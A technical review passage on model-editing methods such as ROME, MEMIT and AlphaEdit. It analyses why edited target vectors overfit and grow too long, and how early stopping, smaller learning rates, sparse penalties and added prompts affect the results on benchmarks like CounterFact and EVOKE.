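Ye and colleagues ran MEMIT's search on Llama-3.1-8B for the 1,031 edits in the main part of EVOKE. They compared the length of each optimized vector with the lengths of the unedited model's hidden states at the same positions. Without the norm clamp, the optimized vectors became extremely long. The clamp shortened them, but they were still clearly outside the normal range. A lower learning rate kept them within that range.

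Unlike the output tests, this comparison isolates the target vector, because it uses the search result before MEMIT changes any weights. So a poor key match or an incomplete weight update cannot explain the unusual lengths.

The clamp's loose setting helps explain why it had so little effect. Ye and colleagues let δ grow to four times the length of the original hidden state. At that limit, the target is three to five times as long as the original, depending on the direction of δ, and about 4.1 times as long if δ is perpendicular to the original. With the factor of 0.75 that the MEMIT paper gives for GPT-J, a perpendicular δ at the limit makes the target only 25% longer than the original. The result may therefore not apply to MEMIT with a tighter clamp.

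The usual learning rate also has a much larger effect on Llama-3 than on GPT-J. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that target vectors for the unedited models have an average length of about 63 on GPT-J and 5.3 on Llama-3-8B. Adam's first update is about 32 long on both models, since both use vectors with 4,096 entries. That is about half the length of a finished target on GPT-J, but six times the length of one on Llama-3. After such a large first step, the search on Llama-3 probably ends at 5.3 only because the clamp shortens the vector.

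An unusual length does not make an answer wrong by itself. It matters because of how the later layers combine vectors.

### Why length matters in a sum

Layer normalization, which comes before each attention or MLP block, removes the hidden state's overall length but keeps the proportions of its parts.

Suppose the hidden state at "Microsoft" is a + b, where a is the shift δ and b is everything else at that position, including what the model encodes about Bill Gates and the year 1975. If a and b are perpendicular, the cosine between a and the sum is

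cos(a, a + b) = ‖a‖ / √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. In the next table, b always has length 1 and the length of a varies.

| Length of a | Cosine of a with the sum | Cosine of b with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

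Lengthening a from 1 to 4 raises its cosine with the sum from 0.71 to 0.97 and lowers b's from 0.71 to 0.24. After normalization, the next block therefore receives only about a third as much of b as before, although the edit has subtracted nothing from b. Gupta and colleagues prove that as one vector in a sum grows, the length and direction of the sum approach those of that vector, even if the vectors are not perpendicular.

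A large shift can therefore outweigh "Bill Gates" without removing it from the hidden state. But it also weakens what the model encodes about Microsoft's founding date and headquarters. This could be one reason an edit that works on its own prompt makes "Steve Jobs" a likely answer to other questions about the company.

Normalization acts on each position separately, so a longer vector at "Microsoft" does not shrink the hidden states at other positions. If a paragraph about Gates comes before the edit prompt, the old answer can still reach the end of the prompt from the positions in that paragraph. Extra length also has diminishing returns. Doubling *a* from 4 to 8 raises the vector's cosine with the sum only from 0.97 to 0.99.

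The calculation shows that the vector's length can affect the answer, but not how much it does in a real edit. Lowering the learning rate changes both the vector's length and its direction, so the comparison by Ye and colleagues cannot separate the effect of length from that of direction.

### Importance hacking after 10,000 edits

Gupta and colleagues used the argument about sums to explain what happens over long edit sequences. They made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, then ran the model on 30,000 Wikipedia passages. For each passage, they measured the length of the vector that each attention or MLP block added to the residual stream, as a share of these vectors' total length.

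| Llama-3-8B | Size of the edited matrices, relative to the original | Layer 8's share of total length | Edits with the new answer ahead of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1 | 1% | – |
| After AlphaEdit | about 2 | 7% | 72.7% |
| After MEMIT | over 10 | almost 40% | 49.7% |

After the MEMIT edits, the five edited layers accounted for 85% of the total length. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". In their view, the edited layers override the rest of the model, which makes the edits succeed but damages the model's other abilities.

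Their own results raise doubts about the first half of this explanation. MEMIT gave the edited layers by far the largest share, yet the new answer was ahead of the old one in only 49.7% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Dominating the residual stream is therefore not enough to make edits succeed. The measure also adds up lengths regardless of direction, so two long vectors that cancelled out would count as a large share while having no effect on the sum.

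To test whether the growth in the edited matrix is harmful, Gupta and colleagues added a penalty to MEMIT's weight formula that keeps the matrix close to the original. The share of edits that made the new answer more probable than the old one rose from 49.7% to 85.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 81.0% to 90.9% on Llama-2-7B. The models also kept their general abilities for longer. This is evidence that large weight changes cause some of the damage, although the penalty also restricts changes that don't affect the matrix's size.

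On Llama-3-8B, the penalty left the edited model's text about as repetitive as before. Adding it to EMMET, the batch version of ROME, brought no clear benefit on Llama-2-7B.

These results provide little evidence about single edits. If MEMIT's matrices grew tenfold at a steady rate over 100 batches, each batch would add only about 2.3%. Most of the Wikipedia passages are also unlikely to be about an edited subject, so the long vectors are mainly a side effect on ordinary text. After a single edit to a fact about Microsoft, the vector at the company's name could be far too long while the vectors for almost all other text stayed the same.

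### How longer vectors and larger weights reinforce each other

Liu and colleagues explain why the weights keep growing over a long sequence. They analyse a simplified ROME update that leaves out C, the matrix of key statistics. In this version, each edit changes the size of the weight matrix by an exact amount:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

Wₙ is the matrix after n edits, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. For the key k of the nth edit, v_old is the vector the matrix produced before the edit, and v_new is the target.

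The formula comes from expanding the squared norm of the new matrix, Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + δkᵀ/‖k‖², where δ = v_new − v_old. The expansion is ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖δ‖² + 2δ·v_old)/‖k‖², and the bracketed part equals ‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖². The matrix's norm therefore increases whenever the target is longer than the vector it replaces. Replacing a vector of length 4 with one of length 5, for example, increases ‖W‖² by 9/‖k‖².

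A larger matrix then tends to produce longer vectors for the next edits to start from. The norm clamp does not prevent this, because its limit is a multiple of the current vector's length and rises along with it. If each shift is perpendicular to the old vector and reaches the limit c, then

‖v_new‖² = (1 + c²) ‖v_old‖²

Each target is longer than the vector it replaces by the same factor, so the growth compounds from edit to edit.

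The prediction of exponential growth depends partly on patterns that Liu and colleagues observed rather than derived. Key lengths varied little over the sequence of edits, and the squared lengths of both old and new value vectors rose roughly linearly with ‖W‖², more steeply for the new ones. When they ran MEMIT on Llama-3 and GPT-J, the matrix norm did grow approximately exponentially.

They then tried to break the cycle by rescaling every target vector to a fixed length, the average from 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model. Rescaling changes only a vector's length, not its direction, so it tests the role of length more directly than a lower learning rate does.

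The table shows how many CounterFact edits could be made to Llama-3-8B one at a time before it collapsed. Liu and colleagues define collapse as the point where a combined score for the edit prompt, paraphrases and other subjects falls to 60% or below.

| Method | Edits before collapse | With fixed-length targets |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
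| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | no collapse in 20,877 edits |

PRUNE and RECT restrict the weight change in other ways, but without the rescaling they lasted no longer than MEMIT. The results are strong evidence that the growing length of the target vectors contributes to the collapse. It cannot be the only cause, because three of the four methods still collapsed within 1,500 edits with rescaling.

Liu and colleagues also measured hidden states at the edited layer on 1,000 factual prompts outside the edit sequence. After 100 MEMIT edits, the average hidden state had shifted and the states were more spread out. Both changes were much larger after 500 edits. With fixed-length targets, the hidden states stayed close to those of the unedited model.

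In single edits, the same rescaling made almost no difference. Over 1,000 separate MEMIT edits, success on the edit prompt did not change, success on paraphrases rose by 1.8 percentage points, and specificity on other subjects fell by 0.06 points. Liu and colleagues also found that, in the quarter of edits whose vectors the rescaling shortened most, success fell by 0.8 points on the edit prompt and 2.8 points on paraphrases.

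This does not show that excess length is harmless in a single edit. The fixed length is the average length of optimized vectors, which may already be too long compared with ordinary hidden states. CounterFact's specificity questions are also about other subjects, so the test does not measure whether a shorter vector makes "Steve Jobs" a less likely answer to "When was Microsoft founded?"

### Gradients early in the search

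Length also does not show how the later layers get from the vector to an answer. *Causal Path Alignment* investigates this in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, using averages over 100 edits. The first measurement, gradient saliency, covers the early part of the search for the target vector:

S(i, l) = ‖∂L/∂h(i, l)‖

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state at token i and layer l, and L is the loss. The saliency is high if a small change to that hidden state could change the loss a lot.

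Above the edited layer, saliency peaked at the subject's last token and the relation's last token, which are "Microsoft" and "by" in "Microsoft was founded by". *Causal Path Alignment* interprets the peaks as two competing ways to reduce the loss, one that changes the subject's representation and one that uses the relation. On this account, both are available when the search starts, but it ends up relying on changing the subject's representation.

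The gradients alone do not show that the two routes compete. The search can change only the vector at "Microsoft". Since the model predicts the answer from the last token of the prompt, any effect this vector has on the answer must pass from "Microsoft" to "by". High saliency at both tokens could mark two points on the same route. Saliency at "by" could also be high because the model predicts the first word of the answer there.

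Saliency also measures only the effect of very small changes near the start of the search. With a learning rate of 0.5, the vector may soon move far from its starting point, and the gradients at its new position could be quite different.

### Causal influence before and after an edit

The second measurement in *Causal Path Alignment* compares the original model with the finished edit. It uses causal tracing, the method by which Meng and colleagues chose ROME's editing position. The indirect effect is how much the answer's probability recovers when the researchers restore one MLP output:

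IE(o, θ, m) = P_θ(o | noisy prompt, m restored) − P_θ(o | noisy prompt)

Here θ is the model, m is the MLP output and o is the answer. The ratio of indirect effects (RIE) compares the new answer in the edited model with the old answer in the original model:

RIE(m) = log [ IE(o*, θ_edited, m) / IE(o, θ_original, m) ]

Suppose restoring the MLP output at "Microsoft" raised the probability of "Bill Gates" by 5 percentage points before the edit, and the probability of "Steve Jobs" by 40 points after it. The ratio would be 8, and its natural logarithm would be 2.1. An RIE of zero means the output has the same influence as before the edit.

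*Causal Path Alignment* reports the maximum RIE across layers for each token position. This maximum rose sharply at the subject's last token and much less at the relation's last token. The paper calls this a "causal path collapse" in which the prediction bypasses the relation. The relation still had influence, however, since its RIE also rose.

Causal tracing is an intervention, so it shows that the new answer depends heavily on the MLP outputs at the subject. But ROME writes the new fact into an MLP output at that position, so even an ideal edit would probably raise the RIE there, and causal tracing cannot show whether the dependence is a fault.

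The edited model's higher confidence could also raise the ratio. Gupta and colleagues found that confidence rose from 39% to 98% on GPT-2 XL. If every indirect effect grew in the same proportion, the ratio would be about 2.5 at every position, which corresponds to an RIE of 0.9. Some of the increase at the relation token might therefore come from confidence alone. Such a general increase would cancel out in the difference between the two positions, so that difference is more informative than either value.

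The ratio is also unstable when the original indirect effect is close to zero, because a small change in the denominator then changes the result a lot. Taking the highest value across layers makes this worse.

The researchers measured the RIE again after changing the search so that it constrained the relation's hidden state. The increases at the subject and relation tokens were closer in size, and the edited models gave fewer wrong answers to other questions about the subject. This fits their explanation, but the new search also changed the target vector in other ways, so the experiment does not show that the more balanced influence caused the improvement.

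### Distances between contexts

A vector that generalizes well should work at the subject's name whatever text comes before it. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* measures how much the vectors at that position vary between contexts.

Before any edit, contexts built from the subject, the old object and the new object produced much more varied value vectors than MEMIT's usual prefixes, which begin with common words such as "The" or "Because". MEMIT's search therefore covers only a narrow range of the hidden states that a subject such as "Microsoft" can have in real text.

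After a MEMIT edit, the average distance between the vectors for different contexts increased. The basic ROME equation shows how much of this imperfect keys could explain. Suppose two contexts produce the vectors v₁ and v₂ before an edit, and their keys match the edit by α₁ and α₂. After the edit, the difference between the vectors is

(v₁ − v₂) + (α₁ − α₂) δ

With key matches of 0.9 and 0.5, the edit adds 0.4δ to the difference. This addition is 0.3 times the length of the original vector if δ is 0.75 times as long as that vector, and 1.6 times if δ is four times as long. The same mismatch between keys therefore produces a much larger difference when δ is longer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, so this equation describes its edits only roughly.

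The distance can also increase simply because the vectors get longer. If every vector doubled in length without changing direction, all the distances between them would double. Comparing angles would help distinguish this from a real divergence, but the study reports ordinary distances. The increase is correlated with editing, but it does not show that overfitting to individual contexts causes the old answer to return.

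### Attention drift

Measurements of attention give the clearest evidence of how the vector leads to wrong answers. Wang and colleagues studied single ROME edits to GPT-J using two kinds of prompts. One kind is a question about another property of the edited subject. The other is a statement of the new fact followed by a question about a different subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in".

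To find where the error arises on the second kind, they recorded the outputs of each block in the edited model and copied them into the unedited model, six layers at a time. The full edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying only the MLP outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying only the attention outputs by up to 3.74. The MLP effect was strong near the edited layer, as expected. The attention effect came from the middle and upper layers at the last token of the prompt.

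The two effects add up to more than the total because they are steps in the same process. The edited MLP produces the new vector at the subject's name, and attention then carries information from it to the end of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that the edit also changes how much attention the last token pays to earlier ones, which they call attention drift. They measured it in several ways and correlated each with the probability of the new object:

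| Change in the last token's attention | Question after the new fact | Other questions about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| To all tokens, summed over all heads | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| To the subject's last token, largest change in each layer | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| To tokens other than the subject's last one, largest change in each layer | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| To the subject's last token, summed over all heads | 0.43 | 0.50 |

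The first row uses KL divergence, and the others use differences in attention weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main trigger is excessive attention from certain heads to the subject's last token. The first column supports this. But for other questions about the subject, the broadest measure has the highest correlation, so changes in attention to the rest of the prompt may also matter.

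Even a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the new object's probability. Correlations also cannot show whether the change in attention causes the wrong answer, because a vector that strongly encodes "New York" might attract more attention and also raise the probability of "New York" in some other way.

The patching experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the attention directly. Restoring the unedited model's attention weights cut the new object's probability by more than half and raised the correct answer's probability by 28.6% in one test and 739.2% in the other. These increases are relative, and the correct answers had low probabilities to begin with.

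The edited weights stayed in place during this experiment, so the model could still produce the new vector at the subject's name. But the experiment restored the attention weights for all tokens in the prompt, so it did not isolate the effect of attention to the subject.

Wang and colleagues used these findings to design a penalty on attention drift during the search. But they patched attention only on prompts where the new object is the wrong answer. They did not test whether "New York" would remain the answer to the edit prompt with the original attention weights, so the extra attention that causes the errors might also help the edit work.

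## Controlled experiments on stopping, step size and sparsity

Wrong answers after an edit may come from a poor search for the target value vector or from the choice to edit at the subject's last token. Researchers have kept the edit prompt, the position and the weight formula fixed and changed only the search, by stopping it earlier, taking smaller steps, or penalizing shifts that change many entries of the vector.

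### Stopping once the new answer leads

Meng and colleagues stop ROME's search when the loss reaches 0.05, which requires a probability of about 95% for "Steve Jobs". Gupta and colleagues propose stopping much sooner, using most-probable early stopping. Their search ends when the new answer is the most probable next token on every training prompt, which consists of the edit prompt and one of its random prefixes. A probability of 35% for "Steve Jobs" is enough if every other token has less. Further steps would raise the probability, but the answer already ranks first.

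They tested the rule by editing 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time with MEMIT, EMMET (the batch version of ROME) and AlphaEdit. The table compares the average probability of the edited facts with that of facts the unedited model had learned in training.

| Model | Facts learned in training | EMMET: usual stop | Early stop | MEMIT: usual stop | Early stop | AlphaEdit: usual stop | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
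| GPT-2 XL | 39% | 98% | 47% | 65% | 14% | 98% | 39% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 92% | 59% | 75% | 41% | 84% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 99% | 61% | 77% | 41% | 75% | 33% |

Llama-3-8B assigns an average probability of 49% to facts it learned in training. EMMET raises the probability of edited facts to 99%, and early stopping lowers it to 61%. Early stopping also cuts the time per edit from 7.65 to 1.86 seconds.

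With MEMIT, early stopping makes the edit too weak. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability averages only 14%, compared with 39% for ordinary facts. This is probably because MEMIT's weight formula never produces the full shift, so if the target only just puts "Steve Jobs" in first place, the edited model may not rank it first. EMMET avoids this problem because it maps each key exactly to its target.

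Gupta and colleagues had to tune the stopping rule by letting the search run for a few more steps after the new answer became the most probable. On CounterFact, MEMIT needed one or two extra steps, while EMMET needed none on the Llama models and one on GPT-2 XL. On ZsRE, MEMIT needed up to five.

Other papers use similar stopping rules. *MobiEdit* (2025), a method for editing models on personal devices, ends the search when confidence in the new answer passes a threshold, partly because some facts take many more steps than others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applies ROME to a small model trained on synthetic data and stops the search when the predicted token changes to the new answer.

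### Early stopping over 10,000 edits

Gupta and colleagues then made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and tested all of them at the end. Each table cell gives the score with the usual stopping rule, then with early stopping. On edit prompts and paraphrases, the score is the percentage of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The last column measures how well the model preserves its answers about other subjects.

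| Method and model | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET, GPT-2 XL | 79.27 → 95.08 | 67.45 → 79.47 | 52.39 → 56.33 |
| EMMET, Llama-2-7B | 94.98 → 96.80 | 84.05 → 88.40 | 55.76 → 58.41 |
| EMMET, Llama-3-8B | 85.03 → 92.96 | 75.06 → 86.12 | 49.08 → 55.74 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 88.58 → 95.52 | 70.33 → 82.08 | 56.04 → 60.03 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-2-7B | 61.10 → 84.15 | 55.86 → 74.94 | 53.75 → 62.87 |
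| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 72.67 → 88.43 | 63.44 → 82.08 | 52.90 → 56.50 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 94.04 → 91.43 | 79.91 → 73.68 | 57.90 → 61.71 |
| MEMIT, Llama-2-7B | 81.04 → 88.43 | 64.67 → 70.83 | 60.95 → 65.86 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 49.68 → 65.78 | 49.29 → 57.58 | 51.31 → 50.25 |

Early stopping makes edits less confident, but it improves paraphrase success in eight of the nine cases. Gupta and colleagues plausibly explain this by the damage that each overconfident edit does to earlier edits in a long sequence. Stopping early reduces that damage, so more of the earlier edits survive to the final test.

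The exception, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, fits this account. Without early stopping, it still passed 94% of edit prompts after 10,000 edits, so early stopping had little forgetting to prevent, and its weaker targets lowered paraphrase success by 6.2 points. On ZsRE, EMMET and MEMIT also kept over 96% of their edits on Llama-3-8B without early stopping, and adding it changed success on edit prompts and paraphrases by less than half a point.

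The gain from early stopping also shrinks when something else limits the accumulated damage. On Llama-3-8B, early stopping raises MEMIT's paraphrase score by 8.3 points, but by only 1.1 points if MEMIT already has the penalty that keeps the edited matrix close to the original. On GPT-2 XL, adding early stopping to the penalty lowers the score from 80.90 to 78.04.

So most of the improvement probably comes from edits interfering less with one another. That is useful, but an individual vector for Microsoft could still fail in other sentences about Microsoft. Gupta and colleagues did not test other questions about the edited subjects, so their scores don't show whether early stopping makes "Steve Jobs" a less likely answer to "When was Microsoft founded?"

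Stopping early would probably reduce overfitting, but the edit might then fail on paraphrases. In the linear example from the theory section, the search moves the shift from (0, 0, 0) towards (4, 0, 0). Early stopping would end it just after (2, 0, 0), where "Steve Jobs" overtakes "Bill Gates" on the edit prompt. At (2.2, 0, 0), "Steve Jobs" leads by 0.4 on the edit prompt and trails by 0.8 on the question about who leads Microsoft, so both answers are right. But it trails by 1.36 on the paraphrase, which therefore still gets the old answer. Random prefixes reduce this problem, because the new answer has to lead after all of them, but they don't change the wording of the edit prompt.

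### A smaller step size

Ye and colleagues lowered MEMIT's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 and raised the limit from 25 steps to 100 so that the slower optimization could finish. They left everything else unchanged, including the objective and the loose norm clamp. They tested the result on EVOKE with Llama-3.1-8B.

The smaller steps returned the vectors to normal lengths. The edited model also did better than one edited with MEMIT-LTI on every measure compared, which were success on the edit prompt and all four of EVOKE's overfit tasks. MEMIT-LTI is a version of MEMIT that adds three constraints on internal states to reduce overfitting.

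The learning rate and the number of steps changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. But the lower learning rate is the likelier cause of the normal vector lengths, since extra steps alone would probably not have shortened the vectors. One Adam update can move the vector by about 32 at the old rate but only 0.64 at the new one. Even with four times as many steps, the maximum total distance falls from about 800 to 64.

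It is less clear why smaller steps reduce overfitting. A search with steps of 32 can jump far past the point where the edit prompt succeeds, so that the clamp has to bring it back. With steps of 0.64, the search can stop soon after the loss crosses its threshold. Smaller steps may therefore help partly for the same reason that early stopping does. They may also lead to a vector with a different direction. Separating these effects would require an experiment that matched the lengths of the vectors found with each step size.

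MEMIT-LTI still used the learning rate of 0.5. LTI's constraints might also help at 0.01, but Ye and colleagues did not test that combination. A method could also beat LTI and still overfit often. *Causal Path Alignment* reports that when ROME uses LTI on Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer is more probable than the new object on only 52.8% of EVOKE's other questions about the subject, compared with 42.6% for plain ROME.

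The best learning rate may well depend on the model and on what the researcher measures. *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) reports a search over MEMIT's settings for edits in Catalan, where the learning rate had the stronger effect. The best value was 0.2, twenty times the 0.01 that Ye and colleagues recommend, but it was chosen using success scores rather than a test designed for overfitting. The evidence for 0.01 comes from one model, so it is a promising setting but not yet a general fix.

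The result is also a reason for caution about other comparisons between editing methods. Wang and colleagues ran their ROME, MEMIT and PMET baselines for 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.5, but gave their own version, which penalizes attention drift, up to 80 steps because the search needed them to converge. Such a comparison changes both the length of the search and the objective.

### Penalizing shifts that use many entries

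Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, proposed sparse target optimization, which adds one term to MEMIT's loss:

L_sparse(δ) = L(δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ |δᵢ|

The sum of absolute values is called the L1 norm. A penalty on squared length pulls an entry of 2 towards zero twenty times as strongly as an entry of 0.1, so small entries hardly shrink. An L1 penalty pulls equally on both, so an entry that does little for the new answer ends up near zero, while an important one can stay large.

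This is what Chen and colleagues observed. The largest entries kept about their full size on average, and the smallest shrank the most.

An earlier paper with a similar aim is *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Its method uses the first half of the search to identify the important entries, scoring each by its value times the gradient of the loss. It then sets the low-scoring entries to zero and retrains the rest with a penalty that includes an L1 term. In long sequences of ROME and MEMIT edits, this preserved more of the models' general abilities. Choosing entries by this score also worked better than choosing them at random, so the benefit does not come only from using fewer entries.

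### Why perpendicular shifts matter

Chen and colleagues' reason for wanting sparse shifts is a theorem about pairs of edits. Suppose edit a changes Microsoft's founder and edit b changes Apple's. If MEMIT computed each edit separately, the two weight changes would be

Δₐ = δₐ uₐᵀ and Δ_b = δ_b u_bᵀ, with u = (C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹k

Here δ is what the edit asks the matrix to add, and u depends only on the subject's key and the keys of existing facts. To measure how much the weight changes overlap, multiply their matching entries and add up the results:

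⟨Δₐ, Δ_b⟩ = (δₐ · δ_b)(uₐ · u_b)

If the shifts are perpendicular, δₐ · δ_b is zero, and so is the overlap, whatever the keys are. The squared size of the combined change is then just the sum of the two squared sizes. The edits neither reinforce each other, which would disturb the model more, nor partly cancel out. (MEMIT computes a whole batch together, so adding separate changes is an approximation. It works best when the method gives a lot of weight to old facts.)

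"Non-interfering" has a narrow meaning here. After both edits, the matrix adds this to its usual output for Microsoft's key:

δₐ (uₐ · kₐ) + δ_b (u_b · kₐ)

The second term is part of Apple's shift, and it disappears only if u_b · kₐ is zero. Perpendicular shifts ensure only that Apple's shift adds nothing along the direction of Microsoft's, so the term can remain and could still affect later layers. Chen and colleagues accept that the theorem does not guarantee that other knowledge is preserved.

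Sparse shifts need not be perpendicular either, because two of them can use the same entries. Chen and colleagues prove that two shifts are perpendicular with probability at least 1 minus the expected number of entries they share. If each shift used 40 of 4,096 entries at random, the expected number would be 40²/4,096, or 0.39, and the probability would be at least 61%. At 64 entries per shift, the expected number reaches 1 and the bound falls to zero. Real searches also produce entries close to zero rather than exactly zero, so the theorem motivates the method more than it describes it.

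In practice, the penalty reduced the overlap but did not remove it. For 2,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen2.5-7B, the average size of δₐ · δ_b fell from 541 to 251. Shortening every shift by about a third would produce the same drop. The entries shrank unevenly, which is evidence against uniform shortening, but the cosine between shifts would be a better test of whether their directions had moved apart.

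### Effects on paraphrases and unrelated answers

The next table compares MEMIT with and without the L1 penalty after 2,000 edits in one batch. For the first two scores, the model must generate the new answer exactly. The last score is the percentage of unrelated prompts for which the model's most probable token is the same before and after editing.

| Model and dataset | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Same top token |
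|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 92.3 → 99.9 | 70.4 → 71.7 | 41.9 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 79.5 → 88.9 | 73.5 → 82.6 | 36.0 → 63.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 75.0 → 87.6 | 43.3 → 46.3 | 62.9 → 67.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 61.2 → 84.6 | 52.2 → 69.4 | 65.7 → 71.6 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 99.4 → 99.5 | 66.9 → 67.8 | 72.6 → 76.6 |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 96.6 → 89.1 | 92.5 → 92.8 | 82.1 → 87.6 |

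Scores on unrelated answers improve in every row, and by about 28 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on paraphrases also improve, but by only one to three points on CounterFact. The only clear loss is a 7.5-point drop in success on ZsRE edit prompts with GPT-J.

If reduced interference explains the gains, they should grow with the number of edits. They do on Qwen2.5-7B, where MEMIT generates the new answer on only 5.7% of edit prompts after 10,000 CounterFact edits, and the penalty raises this to 59.0%. On GPT-2 XL, however, the gain is almost the same with 10,000 edits (13.8 points) as with 2,000 (12.6 points).

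These gains came with almost no change in confidence. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average loss for the new answer rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161, a typical probability of about 98% in both cases, but the edited model's top token on unrelated prompts stayed the same far more often. High confidence on the edit prompt therefore cannot account for most of the damage in this experiment. Early stopping lowers confidence, but it also shortens the search, and its benefits may come more from the smaller shift than from the lower probability.

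The strength of the penalty matters a good deal. These are the CounterFact results for four values of λ₁:

| λ₁ | GPT-2 XL: paraphrases | Same top token | Qwen2.5-7B: paraphrases | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 41.9 |
| 0.0003 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| 0.0006 | 53.7 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 78.7 |
| 0.0009 | 46.3 | 67.1 | 62.0 | 82.8 |

A small penalty improves scores on both paraphrases and unrelated prompts. Beyond that, stronger penalties protect unrelated answers but lower paraphrase scores. For GPT-2 XL, Chen and colleagues chose 0.0009 as their main setting, which scores nearly 14 points lower on paraphrases than 0.0003. This tradeoff did not appear for Qwen2.5-7B on ZsRE, where both scores kept rising up to the strongest penalty.

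Requiring a sparse shift gives the search no information about how the shift should affect other questions. In the linear example, the absolute entries add up to 4 for the shift that fails, (4, 0, 0), and 6 for the shift that works, (4, 1, −1). An L1 penalty would therefore favour the failing shift even more than a penalty on length does. This result depends on the choice of axes, and real gradients spread over thousands of entries, but the example shows why a sparse vector could still promote "Steve Jobs" for every question about Microsoft. Chen and colleagues' specificity scores cover unrelated prompts, so they don't rule this out.

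### The objective or the optimization

Ye and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence that careless optimization causes some of the overfitting. Both versions of MEMIT used the same objective and prompts, but changing the step size changed how the vector behaved outside those prompts. The objective alone therefore does not determine that behavior.

An ablation in *Causal Path Alignment* is evidence that the objective matters as well as the optimizer settings. It changes only the objective and keeps the prompts, stopping criteria and hyperparameters the same. With the new objective, the search first finds a suitable hidden state at the end of the relation, then fits the subject's vector to reproduce it. On GPT-2 XL, this raised the score on other questions about the edited subject from about 46% to about 72%.

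These results are compatible because many vectors satisfy the ordinary objective, and the optimizer determines which one the search reaches. Small steps have an advantage because the search starts from the unedited model, which already answers many other questions about Microsoft correctly. A search that stops close to its starting point is more likely to preserve those answers. But the objective does not reward preserving them, and another model or fact may need a longer shift. Running both objectives at both learning rates would show how much the objective and the learning rate each contribute, and whether a better objective still helps when the steps are small.

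Ye and colleagues found a better vector at the same token, using the same weight formula, so at least part of the failure comes from the search for the vector rather than from the edited position. They have not shown that any vector at that position can make the model answer every question about Microsoft correctly.

There is less evidence about the return of the old answer. Gupta and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested paraphrases but not passages designed to bring the old answer back, and EVOKE's distracting sentences state the new fact. When limiting the shift in the value vector measurably hurt performance, as with early stopping on GPT-2 XL and the stronger L1 penalties on CounterFact, it did so on paraphrases. A shift just large enough for the edit prompt leaves little margin for changes in wording.

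## Controlled experiments with added prompts and internal constraints

Stopping the search early or taking smaller steps can keep the vector closer to its starting point, but neither adds any information about other questions. Researchers have tried to supply that information by adding prompts, such as paraphrases or true facts about Microsoft, and by constraining the model's hidden states or attention while it processes the edit prompt.

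### Paraphrases and other facts about the subject

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of added prompt with MEMIT. For each edit, GPT-4o wrote ten paraphrases of the new fact and ten statements about the subject's other properties, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond", then filtered out unsuitable ones. In their setup, the usual search for the target value vector uses the edit prompt and five copies of it with random prefixes. One experiment replaced the copies with five prefixed paraphrases, and the other added five of the statements about other properties.

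The paraphrases improved results only on EVOKE's paraphrase task and worsened them on all the others. The statements about other properties improved all four overfit tasks. GPT-4o wrote these statements to resemble the subject-specificity test, so part of the gain on that task probably comes from practice on similar prompts. This similarity doesn't explain the gains on multi-hop questions or prefix distraction.

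Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrases teach the model to answer "Steve Jobs" for any phrasing of a sentence about Microsoft's founding. That is correct for paraphrases, but every training prompt still has the same answer, so the loss does not penalize the model for also giving that answer to prompts about headquarters or products. In the linear example from the theory section, adding the paraphrase to the search could lead to the shift (4, 2, 0), which gives "Steve Jobs" a lead of 4 on both the edit prompt and the paraphrase. "Steve Jobs" would still lead by 1 on the question about who runs the company, as it did without the paraphrase.

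How a method uses the extra prompts also matters. Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT the edit prompt and ten prompts about consequences of the edit, treating them all as simultaneous edits. On GPT-2 XL, the edited model correctly answered 20.7% of questions that add a second relation, compared with 38.6% for ROME, and 14.7% of questions about the subject's other properties, compared with 39.4% for ROME. On Llama-2-7B, this approach scored higher than ROME on other properties (48.8% against 29.9%) but much lower on questions that use another name for the subject (8.5% against 47.7%).

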